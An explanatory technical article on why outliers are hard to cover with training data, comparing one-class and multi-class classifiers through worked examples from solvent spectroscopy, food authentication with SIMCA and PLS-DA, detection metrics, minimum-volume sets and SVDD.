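# Coverage of out-of-distribution inputs by training data in one-class and multi-class classification

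## Why outliers are harder to sample than the target class

A classifier is a function that takes measurements of an object and returns a class label, such as apple or pear. A rule for telling apples from pears is hard to write down, but examples of each are easy to collect, so engineers infer the function from labelled examples, called the training data. These can only include classes that somebody thought of and managed to collect. In use, the classifier may receive inputs from other classes, and an ordinary classifier will still give them one of the labels it learned. Such inputs are one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning an input from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data.

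Coverage is how well the training sample represents the inputs a classifier will receive in use. A sample can usually cover the classes the classifier has to recognise, but covering everything else is much harder, partly because "everything else" is defined only by exclusion and partly because it includes far more possible inputs.

### What a classifier learns from a sample

Each object enters as a list of d numbers, which makes it a point in a space with d dimensions. Training adjusts the function f until it makes few mistakes on the sample. What the engineer wants, though, is few mistakes on future objects, which is to say a low value of

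E_true = ∫ E(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy

Here x is an object, y its correct label, E the penalty for a mistake, and p(x, y) the probability density of each combination of object and label. Since p(x, y) is unknown, the average error on the sample is used to approximate the integral. Tax (2001) explains in *One-class classification*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, that for this approximation to be accurate, the sample must be very large and follow the same distribution as future objects.

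In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption. Their example of a violation is a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because an engineer typically splits one dataset into a training set and a test set. Glavin (2009) points out in *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* that both sets then come from the same distribution, even if the classifier's later inputs do not.

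### The target class and everything else

The target class, also called "in-distribution data", is the class or group of classes that the classifier must recognise and that the training data represent well. An outlier is any input outside the target class. Outliers are also called "anomalies" or "novelties". Some authors distinguish between these terms, but the detection methods are much the same.

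Members of a target class share a property that helps a collector find them. Someone who needs photographs of hotdogs can go to a hotdog stand, but there is no comparable place to collect a representative sample of everything else, which in an example from Yang and colleagues includes steaks, rice, cats and dogs. Glavin makes the same point about recognizing Shakespeare's writing. Works by other English playwrights are easy to gather as counterexamples, but a classifier trained on them may be unreliable on today's newspaper or a Russian novel. His main application, telling chlorinated solvents from all other solvents, has an equally open-ended outlier class. With machines, the obstacle is cost. Measurements of a healthy machine are cheap, but a full sample of faults would, in Tax's account, require destroying the machine in every possible way.

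Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that most detection methods assume target inputs concentrate, meaning that some bounded and fairly small region holds nearly all of them. For example, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds about 95% of a standard bell curve. Outliers need not concentrate anywhere, and the region where they can occur may be unbounded.

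Outliers are harder to sample than the target class, but the difference is one of degree. Target samples can also be unrepresentative. Tax notes that apples from a single greengrocer will have that grocer's typical sizes and share of rotten fruit. However, they still fall in roughly the same region of feature space as other apples, and sampling from more grocers would help. The range of possible outliers can also be limited, as when a camera inspects only one product on one set of assembly lines.

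The number of examples needed to cover the whole input space grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Dividing the range of each of d measurements into ten intervals gives 10^d cells. With ten measurements there are ten billion cells, and a million examples would reach at most one in ten thousand. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 measurements and therefore 10^256 cells. This growth is part of what statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

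The target class lies in the same space, and people sample it successfully because it occupies only a small part of it. If target inputs fall in only two of the ten intervals on each of ten measurements, they occupy at most 2^10 = 1,024 cells.

The size of the space of images does not by itself make outliers hard to sample. Most possible images are static that no camera would produce, and the outliers that do occur probably also fall in a small part of that space. A collector who knew which part could sample it, but the definition of an outlier does not specify where it is.

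### No outliers, a few, or many of the wrong kind

A training set may contain no outliers, for example when a machine is new and has not yet failed. It may contain only a few, because the condition is rare or each label takes a pathologist an hour. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review of the field, lists both cases, along with poorly defined outlier classes. Even a few outliers are useful, since Ruff and colleagues report that known examples can improve detection significantly.

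The training set may also contain many outliers that do not represent the outliers outside it. Glavin focuses mostly on this case, which is easy to overlook because a large, balanced dataset looks like an ordinary two-class problem. He uses the term "unexpected outlier" for an outlier drawn from a different distribution than the outliers, if any, in the training data.

More outliers of the same kind do not help much. Suppose the target is the handwritten digit 2 and every outlier in the training data is a 3. Another ten thousand 3s will locate the boundary between 2s and 3s very precisely, but they give almost no information about which side of it a 7 will fall on.

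Survey statisticians know a version of this problem and have a formula for it. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) sets out a result that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018, which splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the spread of the quantity in question, and ρ is the correlation between having a high value and ending up in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but biased sampling does not, and then even a tiny ρ can greatly increase the error. For example, if ρ is 0.005, a sample of 100,000 from a population of ten million (f = 0.01) has the same squared error as a random sample of about 400.

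American surveys of Covid vaccination had a similar problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that the surveys' large size magnified the effect of small defects in data collection and made analysts overconfident in wrong figures.

Meng's formula concerns averages, so it applies to classifiers only by analogy. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) gives a more closely related result about stand-in outliers, which are real or synthetic examples that engineers use in training in place of the outliers that the detector will encounter in use. The paper's upper bound on a detector's error includes a term for the mismatch between these two groups, and more varied stand-ins reduce that term. The paper still assumes that no set of stand-ins represents all outliers.

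### Two ways to draw a boundary

A multi-class classifier divides inputs among two or more classes, each with examples in the training data. A one-class classifier is trained on the target class alone and accepts or rejects each input. Tax illustrates the difference with a plot of fruits by width and weight, in which apples form one cluster and pears another.

The two-class solution is a line between the clouds of apples and pears. Data from both classes constrain its position, since moving it too far toward either cloud would misclassify some of that fruit. But the line divides the entire diagram into two unbounded regions, so the classifier labels every object an apple or a pear. When Tax adds an abnormal apple far out in the lower right corner, the classifier labels it a pear, and it would also label a brick as one of the two fruits.

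The one-class solution treats apples and pears together as the target class and draws a closed curve around them. The outlier in the corner now falls outside the curve, and the brick very likely does too. However, the training data contain only examples that belong inside the curve. A curve that is too tight rejects good fruit, but no example shows when the curve is too loose. A curve around the whole diagram would never reject an apple or a pear, but it would be useless because it would also accept every outlier in the diagram.

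Without examples of outliers, a one-class classifier needs an assumption about them to limit how far its boundary extends. Tax assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the space, so the best boundary is the smallest one that still contains the required share of the target data. Ruff and colleagues find the same assumption, often unstated, behind several standard methods. Real outliers may well cluster just outside the boundary, or inside it, but nobody can check this without examples of them. Tax also expects one-class classifiers to need larger samples, because the boundary has to be right in every direction.

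Two-class classifiers tend to do better than one-class classifiers when the test outliers resemble the training outliers, as Glavin acknowledges. He recommends one-class classifiers when the test outliers will be different. Open-set recognition combines the two aims by identifying known classes and rejecting inputs from classes absent from training.

### New classes, changed appearance and drift

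An input can differ from the training data without belonging to a new class. Researchers call it semantic shift when new classes appear and covariate shift when known classes look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, so *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, counts such inputs as in-distribution, meaning that the classifier should handle them and only inputs from new classes should be rejected.

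The convention suits object recognition better than factory inspection, where the detector should find a scratch on a familiar product. The two shifts can also occur together. Outliers are called near if they closely resemble the target class and far if they plainly differ from it. In the usual image benchmarks, according to *COOkeD*, near outliers differ from the target data only in class, while far outliers also differ in general appearance.

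*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The drift is "virtual" if only the distribution of inputs changes, and "real" if the correct label for the same input changes, as when customers' preferences change.

Under this broad definition, the arrival of a new class also counts as drift, but the term is used inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classifies new classes as "concept/semantic shift", whereas *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) separates their appearance from drift and calls it "concept evolution". Glavin's distinction between drift and unexpected outliers is the useful one for questions of coverage. Drift makes a once adequate sample out of date because the world has changed,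 while unexpected outliers can appear without any change. Newspapers and Russian novels already existed when someone collected the Shakespeare data, so the sample was incomplete from the start.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input an outlier score and reject it if the score exceeds a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of target inputs that the detector rejects, and the miss rate is the share of outliers that it accepts.

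A hypothetical test has 20 target inputs and 5 outliers. Seventeen of the target inputs score 0.2 or less, and the other three score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The outliers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95.

| Accept scores up to | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.45 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of target inputs. The threshold in the bottom row accepts 19 of 20 target inputs, so FPR95 is that row's miss rate, 40%.

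The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random target input, and chance level is 0.5. The 20 target inputs and 5 outliers in the example form 100 pairs. The outlier at 0.3 ranks above 17 target inputs, the next two rank above 18 and 19, and the top two rank above all 20. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 94 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Despite this high AUROC, the detector misses two of the five outliers at the 95% setting.

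FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers disagree about which class counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats target images as positive, so a false positive is a missed outlier. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats outliers as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. On the made-up scores, the second convention requires the detector to catch at least 95% of the five outliers, meaning all five. The threshold drops below 0.3, three target inputs trigger false alarms, and "FPR at 95%" becomes 15% instead of 40%. AUROC is 0.94 under both conventions. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found published figures that have the same name but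 are different metrics.

The miss rate also depends on which outliers are used in the test. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran the outlier detector ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the threshold set to accept 95% of target images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from one outside collection, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from a third, made up of photographs of house numbers. The false alarm rate was 5% in all three tests because it depends only on the target images.

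## Chemical identification and authentication

Chemistry laboratories produce waste solvents every day and have to dispose of the chlorinated ones separately. A container may be mislabelled or its contents contaminated, so a quick test for chlorinated solvents would be useful. A laboratory can buy and mix the solvents it wants to detect, but the outlier class is open-ended.

*Analysis of the Effect of Unexpected Outliers* (Glavin and Madden, 2009) used this task to measure how much unexpected outliers harm different classifiers. The data came from Raman spectroscopy, in which an instrument shines a laser at a sample and records how the molecules change the energy of the scattered light. The resulting spectrum is characteristic of the substance and consists of about 2,500 light intensities.

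### The solvent experiment

The main dataset had 230 spectra of 25 solvents, both pure and in mixtures of up to five. Of these, 154 came from samples containing a chlorinated solvent (chloroform, dichloromethane or trichloroethane), and 76 came from samples without one. Glavin and Madden split the spectra at random ten times, each time using 67% for training and 33% (about 76 spectra) for testing.

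They then retested each classifier with 48 extra spectra in the test set. The extra samples were sugars, salts, acids and other laboratory chemicals, such as sucrose, sodium chloride and quinine, and no substance like them had appeared in training. None of them contained a chlorinated solvent, so the correct answer for all 48 was "not chlorinated".

Two of the three classifiers learned from both classes. Two-class nearest neighbour gives a new spectrum the label of the training spectra most similar to it. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary where it leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. The third classifier, one-sided nearest neighbour, compares a new spectrum with target spectra only, and it works as follows:

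1. Find the m target samples nearest to the new input, and call the average distance to them D1.
2. Find the average distance from those neighbours to their own k nearest target samples, and call it D2.
3. Reject the input if D1/D2 is greater than a threshold.

Suppose each sample has a single measurement, the target samples lie at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9, m and k are both 1, and the threshold is 1.5. An input at 2.3 is 0.4 away from its nearest neighbour, 1.9, which is 0.4 away from 1.5. The ratio is 1, so the rule accepts the input. An input at 0.6 is also 0.4 away from its nearest neighbour, 1.0, but that neighbour is only 0.2 away from 1.2. The ratio is 2, so the rule rejects the input. Dividing by D2 makes the rule stricter where target samples are close together and more lenient where they are sparse.

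The table gives the average error rates for detecting any chlorinated solvent. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming a test set of 76 spectra before the additions and 124 after.

| Classifier | Error before | Error after | Extra spectra accepted as chlorinated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class SVM | 4.67% | 38.24% | about 44 of 48 |
| Two-class nearest neighbour | 6.49% | 35.36% | about 39 of 48 |
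| One-sided nearest neighbour | 10.90% | 11.04% | about 5 of 48 |

The SVM made about 3.6 errors per 76 spectra before the 48 extra spectra were added and about 47.4 per 124 afterwards. Its classifications of the original 76 did not change, so the other 44 or so errors must come from the extra spectra. An SVM that accepted all 48 would have had an error rate of about 42%, not much worse than the actual 38%.

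The SVM was still the best of the three on familiar substances, so the choice between classifiers depends on how often unfamiliar ones arrive. Let u be the share of unexpected outliers among all inputs. On the calculated figures, the SVM accepts about 91.4% of them and the one-sided rule about 11.3%, which gives these error rates:

SVM: 4.67% × (1 − u) + 91.4% × u

One-sided rule: 10.90% × (1 − u) + 11.3% × u

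The two are equal when u is about 0.07, so by this calculation the one-sided rule makes fewer errors once more than about 7% of inputs are unexpected outliers. In his thesis, Glavin ran a similar experiment with 100 random splits and fixed settings, gradually adding extra spectra. The one-sided rule overtook both two-class methods after about five additions, or about 6% of the test set.

The break-even point treats all errors as equally serious, which a real laboratory might not. It also depends on what the unexpected outliers are. If the one-sided rule had accepted half of them and the SVM's results had stayed the same, the break-even share would have been about 13%.

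### Which side of the boundary an unfamiliar substance falls on

Glavin and Madden repeated the test with each chlorinated solvent as the only target. For dichloromethane, the SVM's error rose from 8.70% to just 11.68%. The same calculation as before shows how many of the 48 extra spectra each classifier accepted:

| Target | Two-class SVM | Two-class nearest neighbour | One-sided nearest neighbour |
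|---|---|---|---|
| Any chlorinated solvent | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Chloroform | 37 | 32 | 3 |
| Dichloromethane | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Trichloroethane | 29 | 14 | 10 |

The SVM did better on dichloromethane because most of the extra spectra happened to fall on the "not dichloromethane" side of its boundary. Class sizes may have contributed. Only 60 of the 230 spectra contained dichloromethane, so the training outliers were more numerous and varied than when the target was any chlorinated solvent. But class sizes cannot be the whole explanation, because chloroform had only 79 target spectra and the SVM still accepted 37 of the 48 extra ones.

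Chance probably played a large part. The SVM's decision depends on a weighted sum of the intensities in a spectrum. Training sets the weights so that the sum separates one group of solvents from another, but the data don't determine what the sum should be for sugar. Glavin's thesis supports this explanation. With slightly different settings and 50 extra spectra, the SVM's error for chloroform rose only from 7.26% to 10.81%, which corresponds to accepting about 8 of the 50. A user who saw only that result, or only the one for dichloromethane, might conclude that the SVM is robust.

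A classifier trained on the target class alone is not always robust either. Glavin also tested a one-sided SVM, and its error in detecting any chlorinated solvent rose from 19.18% to 49.84% when the 50 extra spectra were included. These rates imply that it accepted about 48 of the 50. He did not establish the cause, but suggested that it might be the settings, a programming error or the method itself.

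The experiment has other limits. The dataset is small, and random splitting puts mixtures of the same 25 solvents in both the training and test sets, so the original test is fairly easy. Glavin and Madden tried only a few settings, because they wanted to see how each method's error changed, not to find the best method. They also used only one set of unexpected outliers, and its sugars and salts are probably farther from the training data than other solvents would be. The one-sided rule's error for chloroform fell from 26.10% to 18.32% after the outliers were added, because it misclassified familiar solvent mixtures at a higher rate than the new substances. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would handle an unfamiliar substance whose spectrum closely resembles that of a chlorinated solvent.

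### Checking for unfamiliar substances first

The one-sided rule ignores the 76 spectra without chlorinated solvents, which show where the boundary should lie among familiar substances. *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Spectroscopy Data Using Deep Learning and Data Synthesis* (Houston, Glavin and Madden, 2020) presents a way to use spectra both with and without these solvents. It uses the same 230 spectra but takes 24 carbohydrates as the unexpected outliers.

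The best two-class classifier, a neural network whose first layer processes the spectrum in ten separate segments, reached 96% accuracy on solvents. Training with 10,000 synthetic spectra, made by averaging pairs of real spectra from the same class in different proportions, raised accuracy to about 97%. The carbohydrates still caused a severe drop in accuracy, because averages of solvent spectra fall within the region that the solvents already occupy. They make the sample denser there without extending its coverage to the carbohydrates.

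Houston and colleagues also trained autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress an input and try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs inputs well if they resemble its training data, so the reconstruction error can serve as an outlier score. They set the threshold at the largest error on any training spectrum. When trained only on chlorinated samples, the autoencoder performed poorly because its errors for chlorinated and non-chlorinated solvents overlapped. Its errors for carbohydrates were clearly higher than both.

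This suggested a two-step method. An autoencoder trained on all the solvents, chlorinated or not, first checks whether a spectrum resembles any of them. If it doesn't, the method labels the sample "not chlorinated"; otherwise, the two-class network classifies it. On spectra that Houston and colleagues had set aside from the start, accuracy stayed above 98% with 0, 8, 16 or 24 carbohydrates added. There were fewer than 60 such spectra, so a single error would lower accuracy by almost two percentage points.

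The two-step method performs better than either part alone, but it can mislabel unfamiliar samples. The target spectra cover three chlorinated solvents but not others, such as carbon tetrachloride. If the autoencoder flagged carbon tetrachloride as unfamiliar, the method would label it "not chlorinated". It would be safer to report unfamiliar samples as unknown and have a chemist examine them.

### Discriminant analysis and its weakness in authentication

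Food and drug inspectors face a similar problem in authentication, which means checking whether a product is what its seller declares it to be, for example whether a bottle labelled as olive oil contains only olive oil. Inspectors can sample genuine products, which form the target class. Fakes may contain anything cheap, and fraudsters have a reason to pick something that the usual tests are not designed to detect. De Angelis, Summo and colleagues (2024), in *Advancements in food authentication using soft independent modelling of class analogy (SIMCA)*, mention a case in Spain in 1981, when people died after consuming an industrial oil that fraudsters had sold as olive oil.

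Many studies nevertheless treat authentication as a choice between two classes, genuine and fake, and use multi-class methods called discriminant analysis. The most common in this field is partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). The analyst assigns a number to each class, such as 1 for genuine samples and 0 for fakes. A spectrum usually contains many more measurements than there are samples, so PLS-DA first compresses the measurements into a few weighted sums that vary with the class number. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the class number from these sums, and the analyst might classify a sample as genuine if its predicted number is above 0.5.

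A made-up example with two readings per sample shows the weakness. Genuine oils have readings near (8, 3), and oils diluted with soybean oil have readings near (3, 8). The formula 0.5 + 0.1 × (first reading − second reading) separates them perfectly, giving about 1 for the genuine oils and about 0 for the diluted ones. An oil with a new adulterant has readings of (20, 15). The formula gives 1 for this oil too, so it passes as genuine, although both readings are far from those of any genuine oil.

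Rodionova, Titova and Pomerantsev (2016), in *Discriminant analysis is an inappropriate method of authentication*, wrote that the main drawback of discriminant analysis is that it cannot properly classify a sample that belongs to none of the predefined classes. Strani, Cocchi and colleagues (2025), in *One class classification (class modelling)*, call representative sampling of fakes "an unattainable goal".

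Some "soft" versions of PLS-DA can assign a sample to no class. Strani and colleagues think these versions are more flexible than the standard one but keep some of its drawbacks.

### SIMCA step by step

The most widely used one-class method in chemistry is soft independent modelling of class analogy (SIMCA), which the chemist Svante Wold introduced in 1976. It describes how genuine samples vary and rejects samples that do not fit the description. *Class modelling by soft independent modelling of class analogy* (Vitale, Cocchi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method and its main variants.

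The first step is to describe the target class. The analyst measures a set of genuine samples, subtracts the average from each measurement and finds the principal components. The first component is the direction in which the samples vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The analyst keeps a small number of components, A, which together form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Variation outside this model counts as a residual.

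Suppose an analyst takes two readings from each genuine oil. The readings average 10 and 5, and the oils vary mainly in the direction (0.8, 0.6), with a variance of 4. The analyst keeps only this component, so the model is a line through (10, 5).

**Step 2 measures how far a new sample lies from the centre, within the model.** A new oil has readings of 11 and 7, so it differs from the average by (1, 2). Its position along the component, called its score, is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2. The score distance (SD) is the squared score divided by the variance, or 4/4 = 1. With more components, SD is the sum of these terms. Dividing by the variance makes a deviation count for less in directions where genuine oils vary a lot.

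**Step 3 measures how far the sample lies from the model.** The point on the line nearest to the new oil differs from the average by 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2). The oil differs from the average by (1, 2), which leaves a residual of (−0.6, 0.8). The orthogonal distance (OD) is the sum of the squared residuals, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

In step 4, the analyst chooses a false alarm rate, typically 5%, and uses the genuine samples to set limits for the two distances. For example, if SD has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 in these samples, and OD has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02, the limits are 3.84 for SD and 0.384 for OD. This calculation makes the common assumption that both distances follow scaled chi-squared distributions.

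In step 5, the simplest version of SIMCA accepts a sample only if its SD and OD are both within their limits. The new oil's SD of 1 is below the limit of 3.84, but its OD of 1 is above the limit of 0.384, so SIMCA rejects it. The oil is no further from the average than many genuine oils, but it differs in a direction in which genuine oils hardly vary.

The data-driven variant of SIMCA, which Rodionova and colleagues compared with PLS-DA, combines the two distances into one:

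f = L_OD × OD/OD₀ + L_SD × SD/SD₀

OD₀ and SD₀ are the mean distances in the genuine samples. Each weight L is twice the square of that distance's mean, divided by its variance. Here, both weights are 1. The rule accepts a sample if f is no greater than a limit from the chi-squared distribution with L_OD + L_SD degrees of freedom. With two degrees of freedom and a false alarm rate of 5%, the limit is 5.99.

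| Sample | OD | SD | Two separate limits | f | Data-driven rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new oil | 1.0 | 1.0 | reject | 11.0 | reject |
| Fairly unusual in both ways | 0.3 | 3.5 | accept | 6.5 | reject |
| Unusual only within the model | 0.05 | 4.5 | reject | 5.0 | accept |

Two separate 5% limits would together reject almost 10% of genuine samples if the distances were independent, whereas the combined rule keeps the intended total at 5%. When Vitale and colleagues compared the variants, the choice of rule made little difference on 3,035 images of bacterial cells but mattered more on a set of 60 beers, which provided fewer samples for estimating the limits.

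### Rigorous and compliant tuning

The analyst still has to choose the number of components. A model with too few leaves out some of the normal variation among genuine samples, while one with too many captures peculiarities of the training samples, so new genuine samples fit it poorly.

Rigorous tuning uses only genuine samples. The analyst tries different numbers of components and picks the one that brings the share of genuine samples accepted closest to a target, such as 95%. In compliant tuning, the analyst also uses known fakes and looks for the best compromise between accepting genuine samples and rejecting fakes. The usual measure is efficiency, the square root of the product of the share of genuine samples accepted and the share of fakes rejected.

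For example, a model with four components might accept 95% of genuine samples and reject 60% of known fakes, for an efficiency of 0.75. A model with seven components might accept 85% and reject 90%, for an efficiency of 0.87. Rigorous tuning would select the first model, and compliant tuning would select the second. The second model has triple the false alarm rate, 15% instead of 5%. It catches more fakes of the kinds already known, but may or may not catch more of other kinds.

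Vitale and colleagues compared the two approaches on the beers, which included 20 samples of an Italian craft beer called Birra Reale and 40 samples of other beers. Compliant tuning gave higher efficiency over 300 random splits, but they attribute this mainly to the test outliers coming from exactly the same classes as the tuning outliers. They warn that compliant tuning can bias the model if the two groups match poorly. A compliant model is still a one-class model in form, since its boundary encloses the target class, but its performance depends partly on how well the known fakes cover future ones.

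In their review, De Angelis and colleagues describe a test on three kinds of tea in which PLS-DA and SIMCA both performed well at first. When the researchers left one class out of model optimization, SIMCA did better than PLS-DA. In another study they review, SIMCA performed about as well as a discriminant method on an ordinary test set, but better on an external one because it could identify outliers.

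Published results often make it hard to tell which situation applies. Strani and colleagues found about 160 articles from the previous five years on class modelling, the chemists' term for one-class classification. Rigorous and compliant tuning were about equally common in the SIMCA studies, but many did not explain clearly how the number of components was chosen. Some used the external validation samples to choose it, so those samples no longer provided an independent test.

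### When the alternatives are known

Discriminant methods are appropriate if there are few possible classes, the training data represent each class well, and every future sample is certain to belong to one of them, which are roughly the conditions De Angelis and colleagues give. A dairy that handles only cow's and goat's milk might meet these conditions when testing which of the two is in a tank. A discriminant method can then use the differences between the classes directly, and PLS-DA also shows which measurements distinguish them.

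SIMCA can perform worse than discriminant methods because it models what genuine samples have in common, whether or not those features separate them from a particular adulterant. In one study of saffron, SIMCA wrongly passed 10% of the samples as unadulterated, and the researchers recommended PLS-DA instead. In a study of insect flours, a discriminant method classified every sample of cricket flour correctly, but SIMCA was more accurate on flour from a second insect, with 90% correct. These comparisons cover only the adulterants tested, so they do not show how either method would handle a new one.

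Some food studies combine the two approaches. According to Strani and colleagues, these studies first use a one-class model to decide whether a product is genuine, then use a discriminant method to identify the type of fraud in the rejected samples. The discriminant method will still assign an unfamiliar adulterant to a known category, which may mislead an investigator about the type of fraud, but the one-class model has already rejected the product.

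### Three foods tested in 2025

Schneider, Malegori and colleagues (2025) tested rigorous SIMCA on real foods in *Modeling power-based variable selection for rigorous one-class classification with SIMCA*. The target classes were sunflower oil (28 samples), Argentinian green tea (20) and olive oil (71). The outliers were similar products, such as soybean and corn oil for the sunflower oil, and black teas and Brazilian green teas for the Argentinian green tea. The training sets contained about 70% of each target class and no outliers.

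The models had an intended false alarm rate of 5%. Schneider and colleagues checked this rate on held-out target samples and on artificial validation samples that imitate the variation seen when a model is refitted with one training sample left out at a time. The table gives the results of standard SIMCA, converted to error rates.

| Target class | False alarms, validation | False alarms, test | Misses, test |
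|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower oil | 22% | 10% | 0 of 15 |
| Argentinian green tea | 15% | 0% | 4 of 24 |
| Olive oil | 10% | 0% | 0 of 49 |

The oil models detected every outlier without being trained on any, but the tests included few outliers. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true miss rate is about 6% for zero misses among 49 outliers and about 18% for zero among 15. These limits apply only to outliers from the same sources as those tested. The tea model missed one outlier in six, probably because teas from different countries are chemically similar, which makes them near outliers.

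Schneider and colleagues also proposed a way to discard measurements that contribute little to the model, again using only target samples. With this selection, misses on tea fell to three of 24 in their results table, or two in their text. False alarms in validation rose to 28% for both oils.

In all three validation sets, the false alarm rate was at least twice the intended 5%. The test samples gave lower rates, but Schneider and colleagues had divided the data with the Kennard–Stone algorithm, which picks widely spread samples for training. The remaining samples tend to lie well inside the region that the training samples cover, so they are easier to accept than a random batch of new products. The training sets contained only 13 to 50 samples each, which may be too few to capture the normal variation in a food, a problem that a larger sample of genuine products could fix.

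## One-class classifiers: learning from the target class alone

SIMCA builds its boundary from principal components, and the one-sided nearest-neighbour rule uses ratios of distances. Other one-class classifiers use spheres, planes or neural networks, but most are designed to find the smallest region that holds nearly all of the target class.

### The minimum-volume set

Target data show when a boundary is too tight but not when it is too loose, so the usual approach is to fix the false alarm rate α in advance and look for the smallest region that meets it:

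G_α = argmin { λ(G) : P(G) ≥ 1 − α }

Here G is a candidate region, P(G) is the probability that a target input falls inside it, and λ(G) is its volume, which means length in one dimension and area in two. Statisticians call the solution the minimum-volume set. If the target class follows a standard bell curve and α is 5%, many regions hold the required 95%:

| Region | Share of target inputs | Length |
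|---|---|---|
| −1.96 to 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 |
| −1.75 to 2.33 | 95% | 4.08 |
| Everything above −1.645 | 95% | infinite |

The smallest region that holds a given fraction of target inputs contains the points where those inputs are densest. If a point inside the region had a lower density than a point outside it, swapping small patches of equal volume around the two points would bring in more target inputs without making the region larger.

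### The assumption hidden in "smallest"

Minimizing volume is the best choice under Tax's assumption that outliers are spread evenly. In a bounded space X, the share of such outliers that falls inside G is λ(G)/λ(X), so the smallest region also has the lowest miss rate. Qian, Root and colleagues (*A Rank-SVM Approach to Anomaly Detection*, 2014) write the formula with a general measure μ and note that using ordinary volume for μ amounts to assuming uniform outliers. Someone who expected outliers mainly in one part of the space could give that part more weight, which would shift the best region away from it.

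A weaker assumption still gives an upper bound on the miss rate. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) assumes only that the density of outliers never exceeds some constant M, so the miss rate is at most M × λ(G). In a space of total volume 1, a region of volume 0.02 would miss at most 10% of outliers if M were 5. If outliers were bunched so closely that M was 100, the bound would be 200%, which is useless. Finding M would also require a sample of outliers.

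According to *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016), testing a detector on artificial outliers scattered evenly over the space is equivalent to measuring the volume of the region it accepts as normal, and such tests often use too few points to measure that volume, which makes the results look too good. If the region fills one millionth of the space, a thousand scattered points will almost certainly all miss it. They will probably all miss a region a hundred times larger too, so a detector with either region will appear perfect.

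### How a change of scale changes the region

Volume depends on how the inputs are measured. Suppose the target class is normal water samples and the only measurement is the concentration of some mineral, in milligrams per litre. The median is 1, and the natural logarithm of the concentration follows a standard bell curve. An analyst could look for the shortest interval on either scale:

| Scale | Shortest interval with 95% of target samples | Sample at 0.05 | Sample at 6 |
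|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0.03 to 5.19 | accept | reject |
| Logarithm of concentration | 0.14 to 7.10 | reject | accept |

Both regions have the same false alarm rate, and each is the smallest possible on its own scale. They differ because the first is based on the assumption that outliers are equally likely at every concentration, and the second on the assumption that they are equally likely at every log concentration, which puts far more of them near zero. We cannot tell from the target data which assumption is better.

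Changing units, for example from centimetres to millimetres, has no such effect on the ideal region, because it multiplies every volume by the same factor. But it can greatly affect practical methods, which search only among regions of a certain shape.

### Support vector data description

The simplest shape is a sphere. Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin (2004) set out in a paper of the same name, looks for the smallest sphere around the target data but allows some training inputs to fall outside it. With centre c and radius R, it minimizes

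R² + C × Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ is zero for a training input inside the sphere. For an input outside, it is the amount by which the squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The constant C is the penalty per unit of slack.

Suppose 19 of 20 measurements spread from 0 to 4 and the other is 14. In one dimension, a sphere is an interval, and the objective to minimize is its squared radius plus C times the total slack. The interval from 0 to 14 has a radius of 7 and no slack, so its objective is 49. The interval from 0 to 4 has a radius of 2 and leaves the last point with a slack of 12² − 2² = 140. Its objective is 4 + 28 = 32 if C is 0.2, which is lower than 49, and 4 + 70 = 74 if C is 0.5, which is higher.

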